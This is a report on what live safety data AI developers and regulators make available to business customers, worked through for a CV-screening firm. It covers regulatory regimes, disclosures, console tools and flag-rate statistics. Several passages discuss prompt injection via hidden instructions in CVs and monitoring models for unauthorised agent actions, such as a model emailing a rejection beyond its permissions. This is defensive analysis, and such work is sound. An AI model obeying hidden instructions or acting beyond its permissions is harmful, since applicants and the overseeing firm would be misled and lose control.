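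SS1/23 is also more demanding about vendors. A bank should satisfy itself that the vendor's model has been validated to the bank's internal standards. It should verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, validate its own use of the product, and monitor performance using its own outcomes. The board and senior management remain responsible.

A bank that uses a hosted language model will find the validation standard hard to meet without the developer's help. The bank can test the memo writer on a thousand old loan files, but it cannot examine the training data or repeat the developer's safety tests. It would need to obtain the developer's test methods and results, or give a reasoned explanation of why its own tests are enough. SS1/23 places no obligations on the developer, so a London bank has no more power than a New York one to make the developer answer, though it has a stronger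 regulatory reason to ask.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does provide some of that power. Since January 2025, it has governed the contracts that banks, insurers and most other financial firms sign for information and communication technology (ICT) services. Its definition of these services covers digital and data services that a supplier provides continuously through ICT systems, which fits a hosted model well.

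Article 30 lists the terms these contracts must contain. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets. The supplier must report developments that might materially affect its ability to meet them. The financial firm must also have the right to monitor the supplier's performance on an ongoing basis. This includes unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit for the firm, an outside auditor it appoints and the firm's supervisor. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on a different form of assurance.

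DORA gives a customer the strongest claim to continuing information of the rules in this comparison, but it doesn't require a dashboard. The bank could exercise its right through monthly reports, an annual inspection or a screen that updates every hour. DORA is also a resilience law that deals mainly with outages, security and recovery, so a developer could argue that "performance" means response times and availability, not whether memos are misleading. The bank can prevent that dispute by writing the measures it cares about into the contract's targets, such as an error rate on a fixed set of loan files.

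If the bank buys the model through a cloud host, its DORA contract is with the host. The contract must specify whether the host may subcontract a critical function and on what conditions, but the bank will have to make sure that its audit rights extend to the developer.

### Health software and medical devices

HTI-1, a rule that the US Department of Health and Human Services published in January 2024, lists in detail what the user of a predictive tool should know. It applies to developers of certified health software, mainly electronic record systems. In the rule, "developer" means the software company, which would be a downstream provider if it built on someone else's model.

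If such a company supplies a predictive decision-support tool with its product, it must give users plain-language descriptions of 31 "source attributes". They cover:

- the tool's purpose, its output and the uses its maker warns against;
- the data behind it and the steps taken to make it fair;
- outside validation and quantitative measures of performance;
- how the maker monitors the tool, and how often it updates and rechecks it.

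The company has to keep the descriptions up to date. If a tool warns nurses about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a nurse or a hospital's safety team could look up whether anyone had tested it outside the hospital where it was developed, and how well it performed in those tests. The rule's definition of a predictive tool covers systems that learn relationships from training data and produce a prediction, recommendation or analysis, which is broad enough to include a language model that recommends treatment.

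The duty stops at the software company, as it stops at the downstream provider under the AI Act. If the sepsis tool runs on a hosted model, HTI-1 does not require the model's developer to help fill in the attributes. The descriptions are also a written record with updates, so a hospital would learn about the software company's monitoring schedule but not receive a feed of the results.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing the source-attribute requirements as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. A hospital should check the proposal's outcome before relying on the 2024 rule in a negotiation. Either way, the list is still a good template for a customer's questions, because it connects each performance figure to a purpose, a population and a schedule for rechecking.

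The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and most of the information makers provide goes to the government. A maker generally needs the agency's authorisation before it can sell an AI device, such as a tool that finds tumours on scans. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance covering the whole life cycle of these devices, from design through testing and release to monitoring in use. It recommended that makers describe their plans for monitoring performance and use the labelling to tell users about the model's performance and limitations.

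Changes to an AI device are hard to regulate because the FDA authorises a particular version, but the device may improve with new data. The FDA therefore lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they might have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Retraining the tumour detector for a new type of scanner might fall within a plan, but using it for a different disease would probably need a new review.

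A device maker that relied on a hosted model would have trouble keeping to such a plan if the developer could replace the model at any time. It would need a contract that guarantees notice of changes or a fixed version. The FDA can refuse to authorise the device, but it does not regulate the developer of a general-purpose model merely because a device uses that model.

### What federal agencies must get from language-model vendors

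The US government is a large customer. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-26-04, which tells federal agencies what to obtain when they buy language models. The memorandum implements an executive order against ideological bias in government AI, so it concerns truthfulness and neutrality more than misuse or safeguards.

Each agency must obtain at least four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources that help staff use the product properly; and a way for staff to report outputs that breach the order's principles. An agency that needs more can ask for information about training, evaluation results, the controls available to an organisation and any changes another company has made to the model. OMB also advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights.

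Most of this arrives at the time of purchase. An earlier OMB memorandum, M-25-22 (April 2025), covers the period after purchase. It directs agencies to plan for ongoing testing and monitoring in their AI contracts, and to have vendors notify them before adding new AI features to a service.

Neither memorandum gives private customers any rights. But a developer that sells to the government has already assembled these documents, so it would find it hard to argue that preparing them for the screening firm is too much work. The documents would contain little of what the firm wants to know about live traffic, because the four required items don't include a flag rate or a safeguard error rate.

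### California and New York look to catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

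When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that covers the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as trade secrecy and security allow.

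Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers also report serious safety incidents to the office. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so customers cannot get them that way.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the Act in December 2025, the legislature amended it in 2026, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

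A customer's safety team can use the public documents to compare developers before it buys, but they are much less useful for daily operation. A model that gives older applicants lower scores could do a great deal of damage without coming close to a catastrophe as either law defines it. Neither law requires a developer to answer the screening firm's questions about versions, classifiers or flag rates. California requires developers to publish a new report when they substantially modify a model, but a new classifier threshold would probably not count.

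### Why regulators want supplier information and why industry resists

Regulators care about suppliers because a business that uses a model stays responsible for the result. Morrison Foerster stresses that banks would remain liable under the September proposal when a supplier carries out regulated activities for them. This makes it reasonable for the bank to demand information, but it also weakens the developer's incentive to provide any, since the regulator will contact the bank first.

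Performance also changes after purchase. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators recommend ongoing monitoring because products, clients, data and markets change. The supplier can change a hosted model too, so the bank, like the screening firm, needs to be told about those changes to know when to test again.

A third concern is that many firms depend on the same few suppliers. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, citing six people familiar with the matter, that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

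If sixty banks use the same AI tool to write memos and an update makes it overlook some debts, each bank might notice a few odd memos and blame its own staff. A supervisor with reports from all sixty could see the pattern. DORA addresses this shared dependence by letting European supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Shared dependence is a better argument for reporting to supervisors than to customers, because one bank can do little about problems at the others.

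Industry's main objection to third-party risk rules is the burden they impose. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) came out of a review of those rules that brought together banks, generative AI companies and cloud companies, and it led to joint recommendations for reform. US regulators have largely accepted the complaint about paperwork. According to Morrison Foerster, they now call their own 2023 framework "overly detailed" and want to avoid "check-the-box exercises."

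The objection is strong against long questionnaires. If 2,000 banks each send a developer 150 questions, the developer must write 300,000 answers, many of them nearly identical. The objection is much weaker against a standard set of figures that the developer compiles once and sends to every customer.

Suppliers also object that disclosure could expose trade secrets, as health software companies argued against HTI-1. As with the AI Act, this is a better reason to withhold source code or training methods than to withhold a measured error rate.

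### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who provides information | Who receives it | What they receive | Once or continuously | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance, SR 26-2 | Vendor, if the bank can persuade it | Bank | Design, development data and performance, but not for generative or agentic AI | Before use; the bank then monitors | Non-binding, April 2026 |
| US third-party risk guidance | Supplier, under contract | Bank | Controls, test results, performance measures, audit access | Before signing and during the contract | Non-binding, 2023; comments on a replacement close 16 December 2026 |
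| OCC framework for examiners | Bank | OCC examiners | Purpose, risks, controls and monitoring of its AI | At examinations | Creates no duties, November 2026 |
| UK SS1/23 | Vendor, if the bank can persuade it | Bank, which answers to the PRA | Evidence of validation, relevance of data and assumptions | Before use; the bank then monitors | Supervisory expectation since May 2024 |
| EU DORA | Technology supplier, under mandatory contract terms | Financial firm, its auditor and its supervisor | Performance against targets; access, inspection and audit | Continuously for critical or important functions | Binding since January 2025 |
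| US HTI-1 | Certified health software company | Users such as clinicians | 31 source attributes | On supply, with updates | Published January 2024; removal proposed December 2025 |
| FDA device rules | Device maker | FDA, and users through labelling | Test evidence, planned changes, limitations | Before sale and at significant changes | Authorisation binding; life-cycle guidance in draft, January 2025 |
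| OMB M-26-04 | Language-model vendor, under contract | Federal agency | Use policy, model or system card, user resources, feedback route | Mostly at purchase | Directs agencies, December 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Public and state emergency office | Safety framework, release reports, risk summaries, incidents | At each release, with yearly and roughly quarterly duties | In effect since January 2026 |
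| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Public and state financial regulator | Safety framework and incidents | Published framework, then reports as incidents occur | Due to take effect January 2027 |

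## What developers already show the public and their customers

Few rules entitle the screening firm to data from a model's developer, so the firm mostly depends on what developers choose to share. Developers publish some figures for everyone, show customers other figures in their account consoles, and release some documents only on request. Most of the public safety figures come from tests, and most of the figures a customer can get from live use are about its own traffic.

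### From OpenAI's evaluations hub to its system cards

In May 2025 OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a public page comparing its models on four kinds of test. These measured whether a model refuses requests for banned content, whether it withstands jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training), how often it gets facts wrong, and which instructions it follows when they conflict. For banned content, OpenAI also scored how often a model complied with harmless requests. The screening firm would need both scores, because a model that refused every application from a virologist would score very well on refusing banned content.

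OpenAI described the results as a subset of its tests and promised periodic updates, whereas its system cards gave results only at launch. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI ran the tests itself and chose what to publish, so nobody could be sure it would share every problem.

OpenAI now publishes its system cards and their updates on a separate site, *Deployment safety*. OpenAI does not seem to have announced that this site replaced the earlier hub, but an archived copy of its main safety page already links to a "deployment safety hub" beside the card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The site's recent entries include cards for GPT-6 Cyber and an image generator, and an October update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

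The hub showed models side by side on the same tests, while the new site is a series of separate documents, most of them tied to a release. OpenAI warns in its cards that readers should generally not compare new scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The screening firm therefore can't build a two-year trend by copying one number from each card. It has to use the results for older models that OpenAI reports beside the new one in a single card.

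OpenAI also revises its system cards after publication. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and its change log had six entries by 29 September. One corrected the model's scores on a health test, which OpenAI had run with the wrong configuration. A hospital that saved the card on launch day would have the wrong scores, but could find the correction in the log. These updates follow releases and corrections, so a customer can't predict when the next will come.

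### Test scores built from real conversations

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks test models on conversations that represent difficult examples from real traffic, chosen because existing models were not yet responding well. The error rates are easy to mistake for live figures, but OpenAI says they do not represent average traffic. It also runs the tests without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the live product. The screening firm could learn almost nothing from a 5% failure rate on such a benchmark about how many of its million monthly requests go wrong, but it could use the scores to help choose between two models tested on the same benchmark.

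The results on prompt injection, the technical term for hidden instructions like those in CVs, are more useful to the firm. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. If 1,000 CVs a month contained attacks like those in the test, about 2 would succeed, down from about 38 at the earlier rate. However, OpenAI generated the test attacks with an automated system, and applicants' tricks may be weaker or different.

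Test results can also differ from results in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model online, and said it would keep monitoring after launch to investigate the difference. It gave scores for the simulated conversations but described the online result only in words. A customer that runs a counselling service would also want the online rate and the number of conversations used to calculate it.

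OpenAI has started to estimate how a model will behave in live use before releasing it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it piloted a check that used de-identified conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to an earlier model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a method of this kind. These estimates are closer to a service-wide rate than the benchmarks are, but they are still forecasts. If applicants invented a new way to hide instructions in June, an estimate made in May would not account for it.

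OpenAI also now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its users' interests. This data could show what happens after release. The card's safety overview describes the monitoring but does not report how often it flags these signs.

### Counts from live use

Anthropic publishes figures from live use more regularly. When it opened its Transparency Hub, it promised periodic reports on banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and government requests for data.

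Each report covers half a year. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4% of the number of appeals (Anthropic, 2025). In the first half of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of that year (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic banned more than twice as many accounts in the second half of 2025 as in the first, but the totals alone don't show why. People may have misused the service more, or Anthropic may have gained users, improved its detectors or removed a large batch of fake accounts. Without the total number of accounts, readers can't calculate the share that Anthropic banned. Anthropic also publishes the figures too late for daily safety work. It updated its page one to two months after each period ended, so the public would learn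 about a surge in July at the end of the following January.

Some reporting is compulsory. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows official templates and covers the company's detection systems, action against accounts and blocking of links to illegal content. OpenAI also publishes transparency reports on data requests, content moderation and child safety. Such reports help outsiders judge how a company enforces its rules, but they are less useful to the screening firm, whose main worry is a customer in good standing who gets bad scores.

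Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models, and its threat-intelligence staff have described how state-backed groups tried to misuse Gemini. Microsoft has published a yearly report on its responsible AI work since 2024. These publications mostly describe procedures and individual cases. A security team can use the cases to learn what an attack looks like, but it needs attack rates to know how often to expect one.

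### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measured

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared developers more systematically, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earned one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, using an AI agent to help find public information. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge or add to the results, and scores rose by almost ten points on average.

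Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a final average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is not only due to companies disclosing less, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made several others stricter. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

Seven indicators cover monitoring after release:

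- a public bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws in the model;
- a process for outsiders to report flaws;
- a policy on legal action against researchers who test the model in good faith;
- disclosure of major security incidents;
- disclosure of misuse incidents;
- coordination with governments after release;
- a way for users to send feedback, with a summary of what they report.

The average company met three of the seven.

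| Indicators met, out of seven | Companies |
|---|---|
| 7 | IBM |
| 6 | Writer |
| 5 | AI21 Labs, OpenAI |
| 4 | Amazon, Anthropic |
| 3 | Google, Mistral |
| 2 | Meta |
| 0 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |

OpenAI scored one point higher than Anthropic because it published full details of its bug bounty, while Anthropic left out key terms. That difference would matter to an outside researcher, but hardly at all to the screening firm. A company could meet all seven indicators without publishing a flag rate, so a high score is weak evidence that it would provide the data a safety dashboard needs.

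Other parts of the Index are closer to what a customer needs. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked. All 13 companies had a change log for their models, but six, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no protocol for versioning and retiring them. Anthropic met three of the five indicators on usage data, Amazon and OpenAI met one each, and Google met none. No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model.

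A point does not always mean that a company published a figure. Wan and colleagues generally gave credit if a developer said that another company held the information and named that company. IBM and Writer, for example, said that their business customers do not tell them enough about how they use the models. The rule is sensible because no single company in the supply chain has all the information.

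The results are also dated. The Index assessed the main model each company had in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so the scores do not cover the GPT-6 cards. Microsoft declined to take part, so its disclosures were not scored. The Stanford centre that runs the Index has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. The researchers say these ties did not affect the scoring, and they published the reports behind the scores for readers to check.

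The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risk and therefore ask for more assurance. The results are evidence against the view of one company, which declined because it thought this kind of transparency didn't suit firms that sell to businesses.

### What safety frameworks promise to share

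Published figures show what a developer shares now, and its safety framework (its policy on catastrophic risks) might show what it will share later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 such frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

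The review treats transparency as part of risk governance, along with audits, board oversight and decision-making. The median governance score was 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each governance criterion would score 75%, so most companies could promise much more than they do.

The wording of the frameworks makes them hard for outsiders to use. Companies often say they "may consider" an action or will take it "as appropriate." If a developer promised to tell customers about weakened safeguards "as appropriate," the screening firm could not show that the developer had broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. When a company gives no change log or reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. The review concludes that the frameworks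 currently work better as internal tools than for holding companies to account.

The reviewers also wanted companies to set measurable targets that their safeguards must meet once a model's risk reaches a certain level. A target might be the share of harmful requests that a classifier must catch. A developer that adopted such a target would have to measure how much the classifier misses, a figure the screening firm cannot find out for itself.

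These scores rate written commitments on catastrophic risks, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

### What administrators can see

Customers can see much more about their own traffic than the public can. The five vendors' 2025 documentation describes roughly the following tools. Vendors revise these consoles often, so a customer should check the current fields before building a report on them.

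| Vendor | Result for a single request | Summary over time | Record of account activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Azure) | Category of harm, severity from safe to high, whether the filter blocked it | Number and share of blocked requests, by category and severity | Activity log, kept 90 days |
| Amazon (Bedrock) | Rule triggered, confidence level, action taken | Number of requests checked and number stopped, kept up to 15 months | Event history, kept 90 days |
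| Google (Vertex AI) | Category, probability and severity of harm, whether the filter blocked it | Customer can build one from its own logs | Administrator actions kept 400 days; data access 30 days by default, once switched on |
| OpenAI | Separate moderation tool gives a flag and a score for each category | Customer can build one from moderation results and errors | Administrator actions, once switched on |
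| Anthropic | A marker when a classifier stops an answer | Customer can count the markers | Enterprise customers can export 180 days |

Results for single requests arrive with the model's response or soon after the customer submits the text, so the screening firm can act on them immediately. Summaries take longer. Anthropic says its usage figures normally appear within about five minutes, and AWS gives a similar average delivery time for its activity logs.

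Of these tools, Microsoft's summary page comes closest to a ready-made safety dashboard. Suppose it shows that the filter blocked 900 of the firm's million requests in March, or 0.09%, mostly for violence. The firm can look up those 900 applications in its own records. If most came from former soldiers and emergency nurses describing their work, the filter is raising false alarms that could keep good candidates from getting an interview. The firm could then adjust the filter or send blocked applications to a person.

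The page can't show how many harmful requests the filter let through. To estimate that, the firm would have to read a sample of the 999,100 requests that passed. Reading 2,000 of them at one minute each would take about 33 hours, and the sample might still contain no example of a rare attack.

Customers also need to distinguish these filters from abuse monitoring. A filter checks individual requests, often with settings the customer chooses, and the customer sees the result. With abuse monitoring, the host or developer mostly keeps the results to itself. The exceptions are OpenAI's brief safety alerts and the flags that the new Anthropic and OpenAI designs would send to customers.

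Activity logs are easy to misread too. They record events in the customer's account, such as a new access key or a changed setting. A log should show that a colleague loosened a filter, but it would not show that the developer changed its own classifier. If the classifier change affected the customer's results, the customer's safety team might spend a week looking for the cause inside their own company.

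Some useful records exist only if the customer asks for them in time. AWS saves the text of a Bedrock customer's requests and responses only after the customer turns on logging, and the customer decides how long to keep them. If an employer receives a discrimination complaint six weeks after rejecting an applicant, OpenAI's 30-day abuse-monitoring logs may no longer cover the rejection, and the screening firm may never have kept its own record.

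### What customers can get by asking

All five vendors also have trust portals, websites where customers can find security and compliance documents. A typical document is a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Vendors often require a confidentiality agreement before releasing one. The portals may also hold summaries of security tests and certificates for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

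The screening firm can use a SOC 2 report to check whether a vendor controls its employees' access to applicants' CVs, but not whether the model resists hidden instructions. A purchasing team that files these documents under "AI safety" may mistake evidence about the company's security for evidence about the model.

Large customers can also ask the vendor's account team questions, before they sign a contract or after something goes wrong. Vendors do not publish these conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much more a bank that spends $10 million a year learns than a start-up that spends $10,000. The bank might get a call with the engineers who changed a classifier, while the start-up gets a link to the help pages.

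Spoken answers are also of little use to an auditor, so after a briefing the customer should ask for a short written version that gives the model, the period covered and the source of each figure. Smaller companies in the EU may do better with a formal request under the Code of Practice, because the 14-day limit for a response applies regardless of how much they spend.

Developers' public reasons for secrecy suggest which requests they are likely to refuse. Anthropic told Wan and colleagues that the information for 27 of the Index's 100 indicators was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, including the risk that competitors or attackers could reconstruct its methods from details about training data, computing power and model design. The screening firm needs none of those details. Google also cited the difficulty of measuring a model's downstream effects, which is a fairer objection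 to some of the firm's questions but a weak one to questions about flag rates, because the vendor's own systems produce the flags.

### Who offers what

The table lists public figures, customer tools and documents available on request. "Not found" means the companies' public material shows no such offer, though a large customer may still receive the information privately.

| Type of data | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
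|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test results for its own models | Public, at release, with dated corrections | Public, at release | Public, at release | Public, at release | Public, at release |
| Figures or cases from live misuse | Public reports | Public, every six months | Public case reports | Public case reports | Not found |
| Filter results for the customer's own requests | Through a separate tool, plus some alerts | Refusal marker | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the customer sets up guardrails |
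| Customer's own block rate over time | Customer must calculate it | Customer must calculate it | Customer must calculate it | Ready-made page | Ready-made counts |
| Record of changes in the customer's account | Yes | Enterprise plans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security audit reports | On request | On request | On request | On request | On request |
| Customer's flag rate beside that of similar customers | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
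| Regular figures for harmful text that classifiers miss in live use | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Dated history of changes to the vendor's own classifiers and thresholds | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

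## Choosing safety measures that a customer can use

A developer that is willing to share live safety data will still ask the screening firm which figures it wants. The firm can answer best by starting from what it could do in response. It has roughly five options:

- continue as before;
- restrict the tool, for example by no longer sending it applications for laboratory posts;
- add human review, so that a recruiter reads some or all of the applications;
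- switch to another version of the model, or to another model;
- stop using the model.

The firm should request only figures that could change which of these it chooses. For example, if hidden instructions in CVs began to succeed 5% of the time, the firm would want a recruiter to read every highly scored application. It would do nothing differently if the total number of accounts a developer has banned doubled.

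The firm should also decide in advance what it will do in response to each test result. Ziosi and colleagues place this at the planning stage of risk management, when an organisation decides how it will measure success or failure and how much risk it will accept. The firm might test the model every month with 500 CVs that contain hidden instructions. It could continue if fewer than 5 of them raise the applicant's score, add human review if 5 to 25 do, and stop automatic scoring if more than 25 do. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, but setting them early makes it harder for the team to justify a looser limit later, when a large employer is waiting for its shortlist.

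### A minimum set of measures

In the table, "vendor" means the developer or the cloud host, whichever holds the traffic. The owner is the party that can produce the figure and should answer questions about it.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Period | Owner | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Requests a detector marks as possibly harmful | All requests it checked | Daily and weekly | Vendor | Whether to add human review |
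| Block rate | Requests the safeguards stopped | All requests sent | Daily and weekly | Vendor; the firm can check it | Whether to send blocked applications to a person or switch model |
| Confirmed harm | Flagged requests that a reviewer found harmful | All requests the detector checked | Monthly | Whoever reviews the flags | Whether to restrict or stop |
| False detections | Flagged requests that a reviewer found harmless | All flags reviewed | Monthly | Whoever reviews the flags | Whether a flag alone can justify rejecting a request |
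| Missed detections | Harmful requests the detector passed | All harmful requests in a test set or reviewed sample | Quarterly, and after a detector change | Vendor; the firm for its own tests | Whether to add a filter or restrict |
| Resistance to misuse in tests | Attacks that failed | All attacks tried | Monthly, and for each new version | Developer; the firm for its own tests | Whether to switch version |
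| Unauthorised agent actions | Sessions with an action outside the model's permissions | All sessions in which the model could use tools | Weekly; severe cases at once | The firm for its own tools, the vendor for the rest | Whether to remove a tool or stop |
| Time to correct | Total hours from first report to working fix | Problems fixed, with open ones listed separately | Quarterly | Vendor | How long to keep a temporary restriction |
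| Share of traffic monitored | Requests the monitor checked | All requests | Monthly | Vendor | Whether the firm needs monitoring of its own |

Measuring confirmed harm requires a written definition of harm. A reviewer could count every CV that contains a hidden instruction, or only those in which the instruction changed the score. The narrower count is closer to what an employer cares about, but the broader one gives earlier warning of a trick spreading among applicants. The firm can use either, as long as the vendor doesn't switch between them without notice.

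OpenAI's figure of 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra's resistance to hidden instructions is a rate per attack. An applicant who submitted 100 different versions of a CV, each with a 0.21% chance of success, would have about a 19% chance of getting at least one through if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not, so an applicant who learned from each failure could do better, and one who repeated the same trick would probably do worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on the coverage of its misuse safeguards and on their robustness to deliberate attack. A customer should ask about both, because a filter that stops every plainly worded request may still let a disguised one through.

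Unauthorised actions matter once the model can do more than write text. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists them, along with mistakes, as things that effective monitoring can detect. Suppose the firm lets the model email applicants to request missing documents. If the model emails a rejection, it has exceeded its permissions, even if a recruiter would have made the same decision. The firm should count completed unauthorised actions separately from attempts that its controls stopped. Forty stopped attempts and no completed ones would suggest that the controls work, but the firm might still take the email tool away from the model.

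Average correction times can hide slow corrections. Suppose a vendor fixed six problems within two days each last quarter and left four open for over a month. The average for the fixed problems is at most two days, and so is the median for all ten, because more than half were fixed quickly. The customer should therefore also ask how many problems are still open and how old the oldest is.

The share of traffic that a vendor monitors affects how its other figures should be interpreted. If a vendor checks 60% of its traffic and confirms 90 harmful requests, 150 is a fair estimate for the whole service only if the unmonitored traffic is similar. It may not be, for example if it comes mostly from customers with special privacy terms. A vendor might also run a fast classifier on every request and a slower, more accurate check on 2% of them. It could then truthfully report that it monitors all traffic,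 so a customer should ask what share each check covers.

### How many flags are real

Suppose 100 of the firm's million monthly requests are harmful. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

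Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are for harmful requests. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so most flags are false even though the detector wrongly flags only a tiny share of harmless requests.

People use "false positive rate" for both the share of harmless requests that the vendor flags and the share of flags that are wrong. The vendor may report the first as 0.1%, while the firm's reviewers will find that the second is 92%. Both figures are correct, but a customer that knows only the first could badly misjudge what a flag means.

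If the firm rejected every flagged application automatically, it would turn away about 1,000 honest applicants to stop 90 harmful requests. Human review is clearly better, and at two minutes per flag it would take about 36 hours a month. The firm could save time by reviewing a random sample of 200 flags. It would expect to find about 17 harmful requests, which would put the true share of harmful requests among all flags at roughly 5% to 13%. This estimate is precise enough to rule out automatic rejection, but not to show whether the share had moved from 8% to 10%.

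The vendor could also set the detector to flag fewer requests. Suppose this cut false flags to 0.01% of harmless requests but lowered the share of harmful ones caught to 70%. The firm would then get about 170 flags, 41% of them real, and miss 30 harmful requests instead of 10. A firm with one part-time reviewer might prefer this setting, while a firm whose model can make payments probably wouldn't.

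### When a sample contains no incidents

Vendors and customers often check a sample of sessions and find nothing wrong. A larger sample makes this result more reassuring. If incidents occur in a share *p* of all sessions, the chance that *n* independently sampled sessions contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 3,000 sessions, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample this large would contain no incidents less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.1%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of sessions.

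If the firm treats each of its million monthly requests as a session, an upper bound of 0.1% is compatible with up to about 1,000 incidents a month. To lower the bound to 0.001%, the firm would need to check 300,000 sessions and find no incidents. At one minute each, that would take 5,000 hours, compared with 50 hours for the original 3,000 sessions.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers spot every incident. If they notice only 80%, the bound rises to about 0.125%.

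A bigger problem is that sessions from the same source tend to resemble one another. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of sessions per source and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the firm took 100 sessions from each of 30 employers and *ρ* were only 0.05, the 3,000 sessions would provide about as much information as 500 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to about 0.6%. The firm would learn more from 3,000 sessions drawn at random from all its traffic. It would also need a new sample whenever the model version changed.

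### Finding what the detector misses

Missed detections are the hardest figure to obtain because a random sample of requests rarely includes any. In the worked example, a reviewer who read 2,000 randomly chosen requests that the detector passed would have about a 2% chance of finding any of the 10 harmful ones.

The firm can plant its own test cases instead. If it submits 200 CVs with hidden instructions and the detector flags 180, it has measured a detection rate of 90%, with a margin of roughly four or five percentage points. This result covers only the kinds of hidden instructions that the firm thought to test. The firm should agree the test with the vendor first, because a burst of attacks from one account could look like real abuse.

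A vendor can use the detector's scores to choose which requests to review, which customers usually cannot do. Suppose 5,000 unflagged requests scored just below the level that triggers a flag. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of them and finds 2 harmful ones, the vendor can estimate that the group contains about 10. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two cases, but finding them this way takes much less reading than finding two in ordinary traffic. The sample doesn't cover harmful requests that the detector scored very low, so the vendor should also check some requests with very low scores.

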